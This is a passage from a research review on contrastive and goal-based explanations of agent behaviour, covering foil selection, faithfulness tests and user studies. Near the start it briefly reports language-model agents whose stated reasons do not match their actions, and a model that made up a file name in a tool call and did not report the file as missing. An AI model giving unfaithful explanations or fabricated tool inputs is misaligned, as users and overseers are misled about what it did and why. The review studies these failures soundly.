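In three cases that the researchers picked out, the agent walked into a wall even though, when asked directly, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked its answers to six questions during its reasoning. The agent's preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. In 161 changes, the agent abandoned an efficient move for an inefficient one, and in 66 of these all six answers were correct. "I thought the way was clear" would have been a plausible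 explanation for many of these moves, but a false one if the answers reflect what the agent believed.

That condition matters because Okcu and colleagues asked the questions separately from the original decision, and they warn that the answers may draw on information the agent did not use when it chose. They do not claim that the probes directly reveal the agent's beliefs, that the inferred values are its true ones, or that they have identified the cause of each failure. They use words like "belief" and "preference" only for what they measured, not as evidence of a humanlike mind.

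Reading information from an agent's activations also does not show that the agent acts on it. The researchers could predict fairly well from one set of activations how decided the model was. But pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Arghal and colleagues similarly found that their edits changed the agent's moves only when they altered every layer at once. Pushing activations along the tool-call vector, however, did change the agent's behaviour.

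### How to test a contrastive answer

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the criterion that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor changes the decision. For the agent that checked the calendar because emails would disturb the tenants, a contrastive version of this test would need five steps.

1. Define the foil. There are countless ways to word an email to the tenants, so the test has to group actions by meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) does this for a related purpose. The foil must also have been open to the agent. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that explaining an agent's step requires a record of the actions available to it and of the state it was in.
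2. Rerun the agent from the same context many times, to find out how often it checks the calendar and how often it emails.
3. Change the factor that the agent cited, for example by adding that the tenants welcome emails, and rerun it. If the answer is right, the agent should now email the tenants more often. A switch to some third action would not support the contrast.
4. Make a harmless edit of similar length, to rule out mere sensitivity to wording.
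5. Change factors that the agent did not mention, such as the order of the tools. If that makes it send emails, the answer left out a cause.

Parts of this procedure already exist. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) checks claims about an agent by running it on an edited situation and observing its behavior. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) estimates what would have happened if the user of an agent that controls a wireless network had phrased the request differently. Its method returns a set of outcomes that contains the true one with high probability, and does better than running the agent again.

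*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this on a large scale. Its program looks for unexpected behavior in a model's responses, and a second model then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause, usually with 30 responses to each prompt. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one after the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". In another, a model invented a file name for a tool call because a rule in its instructions required it to respond with no other text. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. The program therefore tested its explanation of why the model made up a name rather than reporting the problem.

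In these cases, though, the investigating model gave the explanation, not the model that had acted. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behavior. The models improved at this, including on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training. Training them to explain their behavior in their own words gave mixed results.

A predictor given three tools that describe a model's activations, in words or as lists of features, did no better than it did with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually included both the factor and the behavior, but those from one of the tools identified the factor as the cause of the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

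No published study seems to ask agents why they chose one tool or plan over another and then test their answers in this way. A stated goal would be harder to test than a stated reason for one action, because the result of a single edit can fit several goals. If the agent did check the calendar to spare the tenants, as it claims, it should also spare them in tasks without a calendar or email.

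## Do contrastive answers help the people who ask?

A contrastive answer can give the true cause of a choice and still be useless if the person who asked had a different foil in mind. So we first need to know whether a listener can tell which foil a person means when they ask only "why?"

### Guessing the foil behind a bare "why?"

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, gave 200 people short stories in which someone does something unexpected. In one, Frank wants the room cooler, and the air conditioning would cool it better than an open window, but Sally opens the window. Someone who asks "Why did Sally open the window?" might wonder why she acted rather than Frank, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

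The study used five stories in three versions each, with three possible foils per version. About 50 people read each story with the why-question and picked the foil they thought the questioner meant. Three other groups of about 50 people each judged the same foils by a different question. The table shows how well their choices matched the first group's.

| What the group was asked | Correlation with the chosen foils | Variation explained |
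|---|---|---|
| What could happen next? | 0.58 | 33% |
| Which alternative is closest to what happened? | 0.62 | 37% |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 | 67% |

The first of these groups did not know how the story ended, and their expectations predicted the foil poorly. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that the outcome changes what seems likely. Before anyone acts, Frank is an obvious candidate. Once Sally has opened the window, it is more natural to wonder why she chose the weaker way of cooling the room.

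This matters for robots that try to predict what their users want explained. A robot can decide when to explain itself from a list of the actions people expect next, like the one kept by the kitchen robot discussed earlier. To find the foil, it would do better to work out what someone who has just seen its action would think it could have done instead.

The strong result for the last question is not very surprising, though, because "What could have happened instead?" is almost a definition of a foil. Because the stories had no real questioner, the experiment shows which foil listeners tend to infer, but not how often they infer the right one.

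Four language models did the same tasks, answering each question 50 times. The table shows the number of stories, out of 15, in which each model's most common choice of foil matched people's most common choice. Guessing would produce about five matches.

| Model | Matches out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 |

Even the two larger models were less consistent than people. Their own answers about what could have happened instead explained only 31% (Llama) and 37% (GPT-5.2) of the variation in their choices of foil. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who use chatbots may have to state the foil.

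That may be too pessimistic about current models. Each model had to reply with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning, and GPT-5.2, the newest of the four, dates from 2025. But people also disagree about foils, so no model will always guess correctly. An agent can reduce the harm from a wrong guess by including the guess in its answer. If a robot says "I mopped rather than swept because of the coffee", an owner who wanted to know why it wasn't in the kitchen will notice the misunderstanding.

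### Full answers, contrastive answers and no answer

Winikoff tested the full and contrastive explanations that his program generates. He randomly assigned people recruited online to read full explanations, contrastive explanations, or none.

Every participant read about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue, in three scenarios each. After each scenario, participants said how much they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. Those who had read an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and how well they understood the system. After the third scenario for each system, all participants filled in a longer questionnaire about trust. At the end, all three groups saw both kinds of explanation for every scenario and said which they preferred.

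Of the 161 respondents, 30 failed at least one of two attention checks. Winikoff excluded them and another 27 whose short and long answers about trust were inconsistent. This left 104 people, or about 35 per group.

| What the system did | What the contrastive answer cited | Which answer people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The robot took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
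| The robot mixed the batter by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| The drone, low on battery, flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station | Full |
| The drone gave supplies to a rescuer | It was with the rescuer and held supplies that it had not yet delivered | No significant preference |
| The drone flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | No significant preference |

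The pancake example is the clearest case of a badly chosen foil. The program contrasted flipping the pancake with a spatula and flipping it by tossing it in the air. The first side has to be ready either way, so the filter removed that reason and left only the one about the spatula. Winikoff suggests that participants had not considered tossing a likely option. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have needed to be told that the first side was ready.

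The drone with the low battery seems to have the same problem, although Winikoff does not discuss it. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew off to recharge. A reader would probably wonder why it was not guiding the rescuer, and the answer is that its battery was low. However, the program used charging the battery at once as the foil, so its contrastive answer was that the drone had not yet reached the charging station. This answer named its foil, but four of the six contrastive answers, including the one about the spatula, did not, so readers had to work out the alternative themselves.

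The results for trust were more favourable to contrastive answers. The table gives the median scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Contrastive answers | No answers | Full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

(Another passage of the paper gives the two medians for full answers the other way round, which does not affect the order of the groups.) For both systems, trust was significantly higher with contrastive answers than with full answers, but neither kind differed significantly from no answer. Readers of contrastive answers were also more confident than readers of full answers that the robot had acted correctly in the first two pancake scenarios, and felt they understood it better in the second. The two groups did not rate the quality or level of detail of their explanations differently in any scenario.

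When the robot used the spatula and when the drone went to recharge, people who read full answers were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who read no answer. In both scenarios, participants who later compared the two kinds of answer still preferred the full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce confidence. He cites a 2019 study by Frank Kaptein and co-authors, who tested a health app for children with diabetes and found that explanations made users less likely to follow the app's recommendations.

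### How much the trust scores show

The statistical evidence for these effects is weak. Winikoff compared the contrastive group with the full group in 26 tests. Five gave a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. All five favoured contrastive answers, so there may well be a real effect, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for 26 tests. The evidence for the four clear preferences in the first table is much stronger.

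Another concern is the exclusion of 27 people, a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks, for inconsistent answers about trust. Trust was one of the outcomes under study. If confusing explanations make people's trust less stable, this rule would have removed some of the people the explanations affected most.

Some of the full answers also seem to contain a mistake. In the last two scenarios, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full answers gave its task as guiding the rescuer. The contrastive answers did not mention the task. Readers of the full answers trusted the drone less, which could partly be a sensible reaction to this mismatch.

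A larger problem is that both systems behaved correctly in every scenario. Winikoff can therefore count higher trust as a success, but people who would believe any short, confident answer would have produced the same scores. The study would need a system that is sometimes wrong to distinguish justified trust from overtrust. It also asked people to rate their own understanding of the system but did not test whether they could predict what it would do next.

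### When the advice is sometimes wrong

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested people's decision-making skills and used advice that was sometimes wrong. Their program advises people on a decision instead of explaining its own actions, so the results may not fully apply to agents. But the study does show what happens when the foil is the choice a person would probably have made.

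The task was to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional character. Natalie, for example, is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. She likes indoor and group activities. The program recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable. The contrastive explanation compares it with resistance training, which many people would choose for her, on the grounds that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

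To find the foil, the researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on the choices of ordinary people. The foil is the exercise that the second model rates highest, leaving out the one that the program recommends. The program then compares the two exercises feature by feature, using the expert's weights:

Δ = w ∘ g(x, fact) − w ∘ g(x, foil)

Here *x* is the character, g measures how well an exercise suits the character on each feature, w is the importance of each feature, and ∘ means multiplying feature by feature. A positive difference favours the recommendation and a negative one favours the foil. The comparison of reward terms for the robot in the corridor used the same kind of subtraction. The language model GPT-4 put the result into words.

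The analysis covered 628 people. Each did five tasks alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, and then five more alone. Performance on the last five, adjusted for performance on the first five, measured what they had learned.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the advice when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
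| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

People learned significantly more from contrasts with the predicted choice than from ordinary explanations, and performed about equally well with either kind while they had help. The benefit was small, at eight percentage points, or less than half a question on a five-question test. The advantage of a predicted foil over a random one was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise from the list usually met some of the character's needs. A random foil might do worse where most alternatives are absurd, as in medicine.

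People did not learn significantly more when the foil was their own choice than when they received an ordinary explanation, even though a person's own choice should be the ideal foil. Timing may be the reason, since people in this group had to commit to a choice before the program gave reasons against it, and they felt less competent and less in control than people who saw a predicted foil. They also saw fewer contrasts, because they received an ordinary explanation whenever they had already chosen the recommended exercise.

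(The comparison with people who had no help is less reliable. The researchers excluded participants with very low scores only from the groups that received advice, which raises those groups' results. The differences among the kinds of explanation do not have this problem.)

None of the contrasts protected people from bad advice. When the program was wrong, people followed it more than half the time, whichever explanation they saw. The predicted foil was then also wrong, and usually a worse choice than the recommendation. A program can make a poor choice look good by comparing it with a poorer one, so the higher trust in Winikoff's experiment is not necessarily a benefit.

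The study also found that how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, which is a reason to doubt his measure of understanding.

### Which driver broke the rules?

Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, tested how well explanations helped people understand a self-driving car. He showed 101 people 24 sequences of pictures, including ordinary traffic, near misses, collisions and encounters with emergency vehicles. Each of four groups saw a different kind of caption explaining what the car did. In one near miss, a vehicle pulled out of a side road in front of the car. The group with "what" captions read that the car stopped to avoid a collision. The group with "why not" captions read that the car couldn't continue because the other vehicle was in its way, and that vehicles on side roads have to yield.

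Participants then took a quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions about scenes without captions. They had to identify who had broken a rule, predict the car's next action, or pick the statement that best fitted the scene. They also rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Caption | People | Average quiz score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
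| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |

The "why not" group did significantly better overall than the "what" and "what if" groups, but Omeiza reports no significant overall advantage over the "why" group. On the ten questions about who had broken the rules, the "why not" group did better than all three others. In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues therefore recommend contrastive explanations for holding autonomous vehicles to account. They also find that the type of explanation matters most in emergencies and collisions.

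However, the captions differed in content as well as form. Omeiza wrote them by hand from templates. For near misses and collisions, the "why not" template required an emphatic statement of the traffic rule, while the "why" template required only a mention of the offence. The quiz tested knowledge of the rules. This difference can't explain the whole result, because the two templates required the same information in emergencies and the "why not" group still did much better. In near misses, where its captions had the extra information, the group did not clearly do better.

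Better understanding did not make people trust the car more. On most measures trust fell during the study, and a person's quiz score was unrelated to the change in their trust (correlation 0.04). One participant had learned that the car always follows the rules, and now worried about what would happen when other drivers did not. That worry was reasonable given the scenes in which rule-breaking drivers caused collisions, so lower trust may sometimes mean that an explanation has worked.

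### The most useful explanation was the least popular

In the driving study, the "why" group's captions were rated highest, although the "why not" group had the best quiz scores. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) found a wider gap between what people liked and what helped them.

Researchers trained three simulated cars on a motorway with different rewards for driving fast, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants watched a car in four situations and were asked which of two rewards it prioritised. The question concerned the car's goals, although the explanations were about single actions.

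One explanation was a video showing what the car did and what it would have done if it had first taken its second-best action. Another was a bar chart that split the reward the car expected from its action into terms. A third combined the two, with bars for both actions. In the first study, each person saw one type of explanation, or only clips of the car driving. In the second, each person saw all three types.

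| Explanation | Correct in the first study (115 people) | Correct in the second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving clips only | 31% | – |
| Video of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Video and bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining the video and the bars clearly worked best. The video shows how two courses of action differ, and the bars show which of those differences matter to the agent. Neither helped much alone. If people had only two rewards to choose from, guessing would have got half the answers right, although Amitai and colleagues describe these scores as better than random.

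In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the video first among the three explanations, and 53% ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination too confusing. The second study always showed the combination after the other two, so practice may have helped people use it. But the first study did not have this problem and gave almost the same result. In the first study, average satisfaction was highest in the group that saw only the driving clips, which also had the lowest scores, though the differences between groups were not significant.

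Other experiments also found that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. Users of *ACTER* (2024), a program that finds alternative sequences of actions for an agent trained by reward, preferred its counterfactual explanations to simpler ones but did not get better at diagnosing or correcting the agent's failures. In the study of 131 people planning a family's afternoon, fluent answers got higher ratings but did not lead to significantly better plans. Explanations can improve performance. The generated pictures of an agent's expected world helped people find out why it had failed, which researchers learned by testing what people could do with the pictures.

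### Reasons that cite goals and reasons that cite beliefs

Older research examines which kind of reason people want, whether or not the explanation is contrastive. For example, a robot could explain flipping a pancake by citing a goal (cooking the pancake) or a belief (that the first side is ready).

In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Broekens, Harbers and colleagues compared three simple rules for explaining the actions of an agent that cooks pancakes. Depending on the rule, an explanation gave the nearest goal above the action in the goal-plan tree, the belief that made the action possible, or the next step. Thirty people, ten for each rule, rated explanations of 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness.

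Explanations that cited the goal did slightly better on average, but for some actions people preferred to hear about the next step. When participants built their own explanations from the tree, they included the goal and at least one other element. For an action in a fixed sequence, they added the belief that made the action possible. For a choice between alternatives, they also added the condition on the goal above it.

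Broekens and colleagues recommend giving the nearest goal by default and adding beliefs for types of action that need them. Their study had only ten people per rule, so this recommendation is just a starting point. Winikoff reports that results also varied by scenario in another 2010 study, by Maaike Harbers and co-authors, and in a 2017 study by Kaptein and others, which compared the use of goals and beliefs in explanations a robot gave to children and adults.

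Later studies have added other kinds of reason and examined differences between users. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found that people were especially likely to prefer explanations that included valuings (preferences among the available options), and found evidence that an explanation with a single reason is too short. Kopecka, Such and Luck compared explanations by goal, by belief and by both for a household robot, and examined whether the usefulness of these explanations depends on characteristics of the user, such as how rational and autonomous the user thinks the robot is.

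Winikoff's 2026 experiment also bears on this question, though he did not design it to. All six full answers included a goal, while all six contrastive answers cited only beliefs. The filter left the goals out because wanting to make pancakes, for example, is no reason to use a spatula rather than toss the pancake. So the answers without goals earned more trust, which seems to contradict the advice from 2010.

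The two results may be compatible. The 2010 rule cited only the nearest goal, while the full answers also repeated the overall goal of making pancakes, which readers already knew from the introduction. The full answers were also longer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of citing goals from the effect of length. The experiment only partly supports the finding that single reasons are too short. Four of the contrastive answers gave just one reason, and people preferred the contrastive answer in two of those cases and the full answer in the other two. None of the 12 answers contained a valuing, the kind of reason people had liked most in 2023.

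### What these experiments did not measure

In all of these studies, "goal-based" describes an answer to a question about an action. None measured how well people understand an explanation of why an agent chose one goal over another. The study of a drone that left a rescuer so it could recharge its battery came closest, but neither of the drone's explanations contrasted the two goals. Amitai and colleagues asked which of two rewards a car prioritized, but not why.

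The experiments also did not compare faithful explanations with false ones that sounded equally good. People could easily rate both the same for trust and satisfaction. Asking people to predict the agent's behaviour in a new situation would be more likely to reveal the difference, because a false reason should lead to wrong predictions.

It is also unknown how contrastive answers affect people's ability to notice an agent's mistakes. Winikoff's systems made no mistakes, and when the exercise program was wrong, its foil was wrong too. A better test would have the drone sometimes act wrongly, such as by flying to the depot when it already had the supplies. If readers of contrastive answers still trusted the drone more than other readers did, the answers would be causing overtrust.

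## Why does explaining the goal not explain the action, or the action the goal?

The contrastive answer about the search-and-rescue drone explained why it flew to the charging station, but not why it gave up guiding the rescuer. A better foil would have helped, but four gaps between explaining a goal and explaining an action would remain: a goal permits many actions, an action fits many goals, the choice of goal depends on which plans are feasible, and methods that explain actions take the top-level goal as given.

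### A robot with two goals

A robot might have two goals to achieve by ten o'clock: mopping a meeting room and recharging for a delivery round. Both are top-level goals, meaning they serve no other goal in its program. The robot has two plans for each.

| Goal | Plan | Condition | Steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop the room | Tank | The tank holds enough water | Drive to the room, mop | 20 |
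| Mop the room | Sink | The sink is free | Drive to the sink, fill the tank, drive to the room, mop | 30 |
| Recharge | Charger | The charger is free | Drive to the charger, charge | 40 |
| Recharge | Swap | A technician is on duty | Drive to the workshop, get a new battery | 10 |

It is 9:15. The tank holds enough water, and the sink and the charger are free, but the technician is away. Mopping and charging would take at least 60 minutes together, and the robot has 45, so it drops the goal of recharging, drives to the room and mops.

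### One goal, many actions

Suppose the owner asks, "Why did you drive to the room rather than to the sink?" and the robot replies that it wanted to mop the room. That goal caused the drive, but driving to the sink would also have served it, so the reply fails Lipton's difference condition.

Mentioning the full tank improves the answer but still leaves it incomplete, because the sink plan was also available. The robot needs to explain how it chooses between two plans that would both work, for example by taking the shorter one.

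A goal can explain an action when the foil serves a different goal. For example, Miller's planner mopped rather than swept because nobody had given it the goal of removing dust. So if a program cites the nearest goal by default, its answer will explain the action for some foils but not for others.

An agent's goal and beliefs together do not always explain its action. Okcu and colleagues studied a language-model agent that had only one goal, and it sometimes walked into a wall that it had correctly reported when asked.

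### One action, many goals

Now suppose the room and the charger lie off the same corridor, the room to the left at the far end and the charger to the right. Someone who sees the robot set off down the corridor cannot tell whether it is going to mop or recharge. Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its behavior.

Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, describe a program that explains inferences about an agent's goal. They first showed 36 people clips of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to marked places, and asked them to guess the player's goal and give reasons. Many pointed to a single telling move, such as stepping above a box to push it down.

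The program explains the output of an existing goal recognizer, which works in three steps:

1. It finds the best plan from the agent's starting point to each possible goal.
2. After each move, it finds the best way to continue to each goal, and joins this to the moves the agent has already made.
3. It compares the two plans for each goal. The closer they are, the more probable the goal.

The explainer then scores each move *oᵢ* by how strongly the evidence favors a goal *g* over a rival *g′*:

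woe(g/g′ : oᵢ) = log [ P(g | o₁, …, oᵢ) / P(g′ | o₁, …, oᵢ) ]

The program explains why it inferred *g* by citing the move with the highest score. It explains why it did not infer *g′* by citing the move with the lowest score, leaving out early moves that did not separate the goals. It also runs a planner to find what the agent would have done at that point if *g′* had been its goal. For the mopping robot, the explanation would be that it turned left at the end of the corridor, and would have turned right if it had been going to recharge.

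In Alshehri and colleagues' example, an agent crosses a grid that has three possible goals. The table compares the inferred goal with the first of the two alternatives. The last column, which is not part of their method, shows how much each move added to the score.

| Move | Score | Added by this move |
|---|---|---|
| Right, from cell 23 to 24 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Right, from cell 24 to 25 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
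| Right, from cell 25 to 26 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Up, from cell 26 to 17 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

The program explains the inferred goal by the last move because that move has the highest score. But the score is a running total, and the last move added the least to it. The statistician I. J. Good defined the weight of evidence as the change it produces in the log-odds. The formula above equals that change only if the two goals were equally probable before the move, which is true only in the first row. The last move is still a good explanation for someone who had the third goal in mind, since no earlier move ruled that goal out. For someone who had the first rival in mind, the turn away from it at cell 23 would be a better explanation.

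This may account for some of the program's disagreements with people. Three annotators picked the most important moves in 15 Sokoban scenarios. The program's choices fully matched theirs in 11 scenarios for why it inferred the goal, and in 14 for why it did not infer another. In one of the disagreements, the annotators chose an early move that the program ranked last. Alshehri and colleagues suspect that the annotators confused the two questions, and all three preferred the program's explanations when they later saw both. But the annotators may also have been looking for the move that first revealed the goal.

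In a second study, 65 people saw the recognizer's output and predicted a player's goal. Those who also saw explanations did significantly better. The explanations also improved decisions in a third study, in which 280 people judged whether ships were acting illegally.

da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, score each observation by the change it makes:

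C(oₜ, G) = [P(G | o₁, …, oₜ) − P(G | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)] × γ^(T − t)

Here T is the number of observations so far, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes older observations count for less. The formula avoids the running total, but it also removes the foil, because it measures support for one goal without comparing it with another.

Their program can also generate critiques of the recognizer. In one example, the recognizer infers that a team of planetary rovers is on mission 2 or mission 6. The critique is that one rover has just driven somewhere that helps with neither, while every observation fits missions 1 and 4. In their study, people rated explanations with such critiques as better in most respects than explanations without them, but stuck with the recognizer's prediction even when a critique exposed its flaws.

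Even a perfect goal recognizer would not explain goal selection. The left turn is evidence that the robot was going to mop, but the robot turned left because it had already chosen to mop. If its owner asks "Why mop rather than recharge?" and the robot answers "Because I turned left", the owner learns how an observer could identify the goal, but not why the robot chose it.

### The choice of goal depends on the plans

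The robot gave up recharging because it could not do both jobs by ten. Whether it can do both depends on the plans:

| | Charger (40 minutes) | Swap (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Tank (20 minutes) | 60 | 30 |
| Sink (30 minutes) | 70 | 40 |

With 45 minutes left, the robot has time to mop by either method and get a battery swap, but not to mop and use the charger. The two goals conflict only because the technician is away. A good answer to "Why mop rather than recharge?" should therefore mention the technician, even though the technician appears only in the condition for the battery swap, a plan the robot never used.

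Jasinski's status method would leave this out because it does not look at the actions inside the plans. It would answer that mopping and recharging conflict and that mopping ranks higher. If the technician were on duty the next morning, the robot would pursue both goals, and the method would report no conflict without showing what had changed. The argumentation method does work out conflicts from plans, but its answers also cite only the resulting conflict between the goals. An owner who knew the technician would be off duty could find someone else to swap the battery.

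The choice of plan for one goal can also depend on another goal. Suppose the technician is on duty but only 35 minutes are left. The only pair of plans that fits is the tank and the swap. If the owner asks why the robot drove to the room rather than to the sink, the answer is that filling the tank would have left too little time to recharge. A goal-plan tree for mopping does not contain that reason, because recharging is a separate goal that neither way of mopping serves.

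Feasibility also complicates explanations that start from observed behavior. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, builds on a method that estimates how strongly an agent intends something from how likely it is to achieve it. The estimate combines two probabilities at each step:

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The probability that an agent reaches a goal depends on the probability that it chooses action *a* in state *s* and the probability that the action leads to state *s′*. A low probability of reaching the goal can mean that the agent did not choose to pursue it or that circumstances prevented it from succeeding. If a robot is charged by ten on 30% of mornings, it may rank recharging low, or the charger may often be occupied.

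Montese proposes comparing the estimate with the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to serve that goal. If the highest value is also 30%, the robot is doing all it can, but if it is 100%, the robot is choosing to do something else. This comparison, which is still work in progress, would separate what the agent pursues from what is possible, but would not by itself explain why the agent prefers one goal to another.

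### Explanations of actions stop below the goal

The owner's most natural question is "Why did you drive to the room rather than to the charger?" Although both are actions, driving to the charger is not a valid foil in an action explanation under Winikoff's definition, because the two actions have no common ancestor at which the agent chose between them. Driving to the room is below the goal of mopping in one goal-plan tree, and driving to the charger is below the goal of recharging in another.

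The program might apply its filter anyway, since the owner has named the foil. The filter removes what the two actions share, but they share nothing, so it would remove nothing. The program would answer that the robot wanted to mop with the water in its tank, that the tank held enough, and that the robot preferred this to filling up at the sink. These reasons are all about how to mop, and none concerns recharging.

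A programmer could join the trees by placing both goals under an artificial root, such as "be ready by ten". Winikoff's drone seems to have such a root, because its explanations cite a general goal of supporting search-and-rescue operations. Whether this helps depends on whether the agent must carry out one of the root's branches or all of them.

| Foil for driving to the room | Separate trees | Root of type "one" | Root of type "all" |
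|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to the sink | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Driving to the charger | Not valid | Valid | Not valid |

If the root were of type "one", the answer would include the robot's preference for mopping over recharging. But the method infers this preference from the fact that the robot mopped. The answer would still omit the technician, because the filter checks the conditions of the branches at the choice point, not those of the plans further down the rejected branch.

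Questions about order fail even when the goals share a root. Suppose the technician is on duty, and the robot mops and then drives to the workshop. The owner asks why it drove to the room rather than to the workshop. The robot carries out both goals, so the root should be of type "all", which is not a choice point. Driving to the workshop also doesn't fit Winikoff's informal description of a valid foil as something the agent did not do, because the robot drives there 20 minutes later.

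Interleaving, in which an agent switches between unfinished plans, causes the same problem. If the technician is about to leave, the robot may break off mopping, get its new battery and return. The question "Why did you drive to the workshop rather than carry on mopping?" again compares two actions that serve different goals. Mopping is also not a valid foil because it is the second step of its plan, and a foil must be a possible first step. All these failures follow from the definitions, but Winikoff does not report them as results, and his experiments did not test such questions.

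Some programs keep track of interleaved plans. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues explain agents written in the BDI language Gwendolen. Their program numbers each intention so that it can trace an action to the right plan when the agent is working on several intentions. It also logs every switch between intentions, but its rules for answering questions do not cover these switches. By default, Gwendolen keeps intentions in a queue and works on each in turn, so a faithful answer about the workshop might be that recharging was next in the queue.

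The same program can trace an action back through plans and subgoals to a top-level goal. If the agent had that goal from the beginning, the last reason in the chain is "start". Koeman and colleagues left "why not" questions for later work.

### Purposes and mechanisms in driving

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a program that explains a self-driving car's actions both by their purpose and by what other vehicles were doing. In one example, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. A passenger who asks why learns that this shortens the journey. If the passenger then asks why changing lanes is faster, the answer is that the other vehicle is slower and is braking.

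CEMA finds these reasons by simulation:

1. It goes back to a moment before the action.
2. It simulates what could have happened from there, 100 times in the experiments. The car performs the action in some runs but not in others.
3. To find the purpose, it subtracts the average rewards in runs without the action from those in runs with it. The rewards cover such things as travel time, collisions and jerky movement.
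4. To find the mechanism, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts from the vehicles' behavior whether the car performs the action. It then cites the features that matter most to the prediction.

Two hundred people rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as the best ones other participants had written. Trust was slightly higher among people who had seen explanations. The study did not test whether giving both kinds of reason works better than giving one.

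CEMA can answer "Why aren't you going straight?" because the car could have gone straight to the same destination. It could therefore help the robot's owner compare the room with the sink, if someone added the water level to the features it uses. However, it compares runs that contain an action with all the runs that do not, so when there are several foils, its answer about one may mix in the others.

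CEMA takes the agent's goal as given, so it cannot explain the choice between mopping and recharging. If the goal is a clean room, its explanation would be that driving to the charger increases the time to the goal, which is true only because the robot has already chosen to mop. The "purpose" in these explanations is a reward, such as a shorter journey, not one of several competing goals.

The program's successor, AXIS, lets a language model choose what to simulate. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give the model four commands, which add a vehicle, remove one, make one behave differently, or look up what one was doing. To explain a lane change, for example, the model removes the vehicle ahead, and the simulated car stays in its lane. The model then makes the car stay in its lane with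 the other vehicle present, which is less safe and less efficient. After several rounds, it writes an explanation.

The researchers tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models and used another language model as the judge. Compared with simpler methods, AXIS raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for all five models. For four of them, it also raised the judge's accuracy in predicting a vehicle's destination by 23%. So when an action fits many goals, explaining the action can help a reader infer which goal the agent has.

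AXIS answers questions about actions. Its commands can add a vehicle with a destination, but they can't change an existing vehicle's destination. Even if they could, simulating a mopping robot would show how it would behave if its goal were to recharge, not why its goal was to mop.

### Recording each decision as the agent makes it

An agent could instead record its reasons at every level while it runs. *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey, 2024) proposes a standard form for this, called TriQPAN (trigger, query, process, action and notify). When an event triggers a decision, the agent looks up the information it needs, processes it and acts. It then stores a record of the trigger, the information, the criteria and the result. The record of one decision can trigger the next, so adopting a goal leads to activating it and then to selecting a plan.

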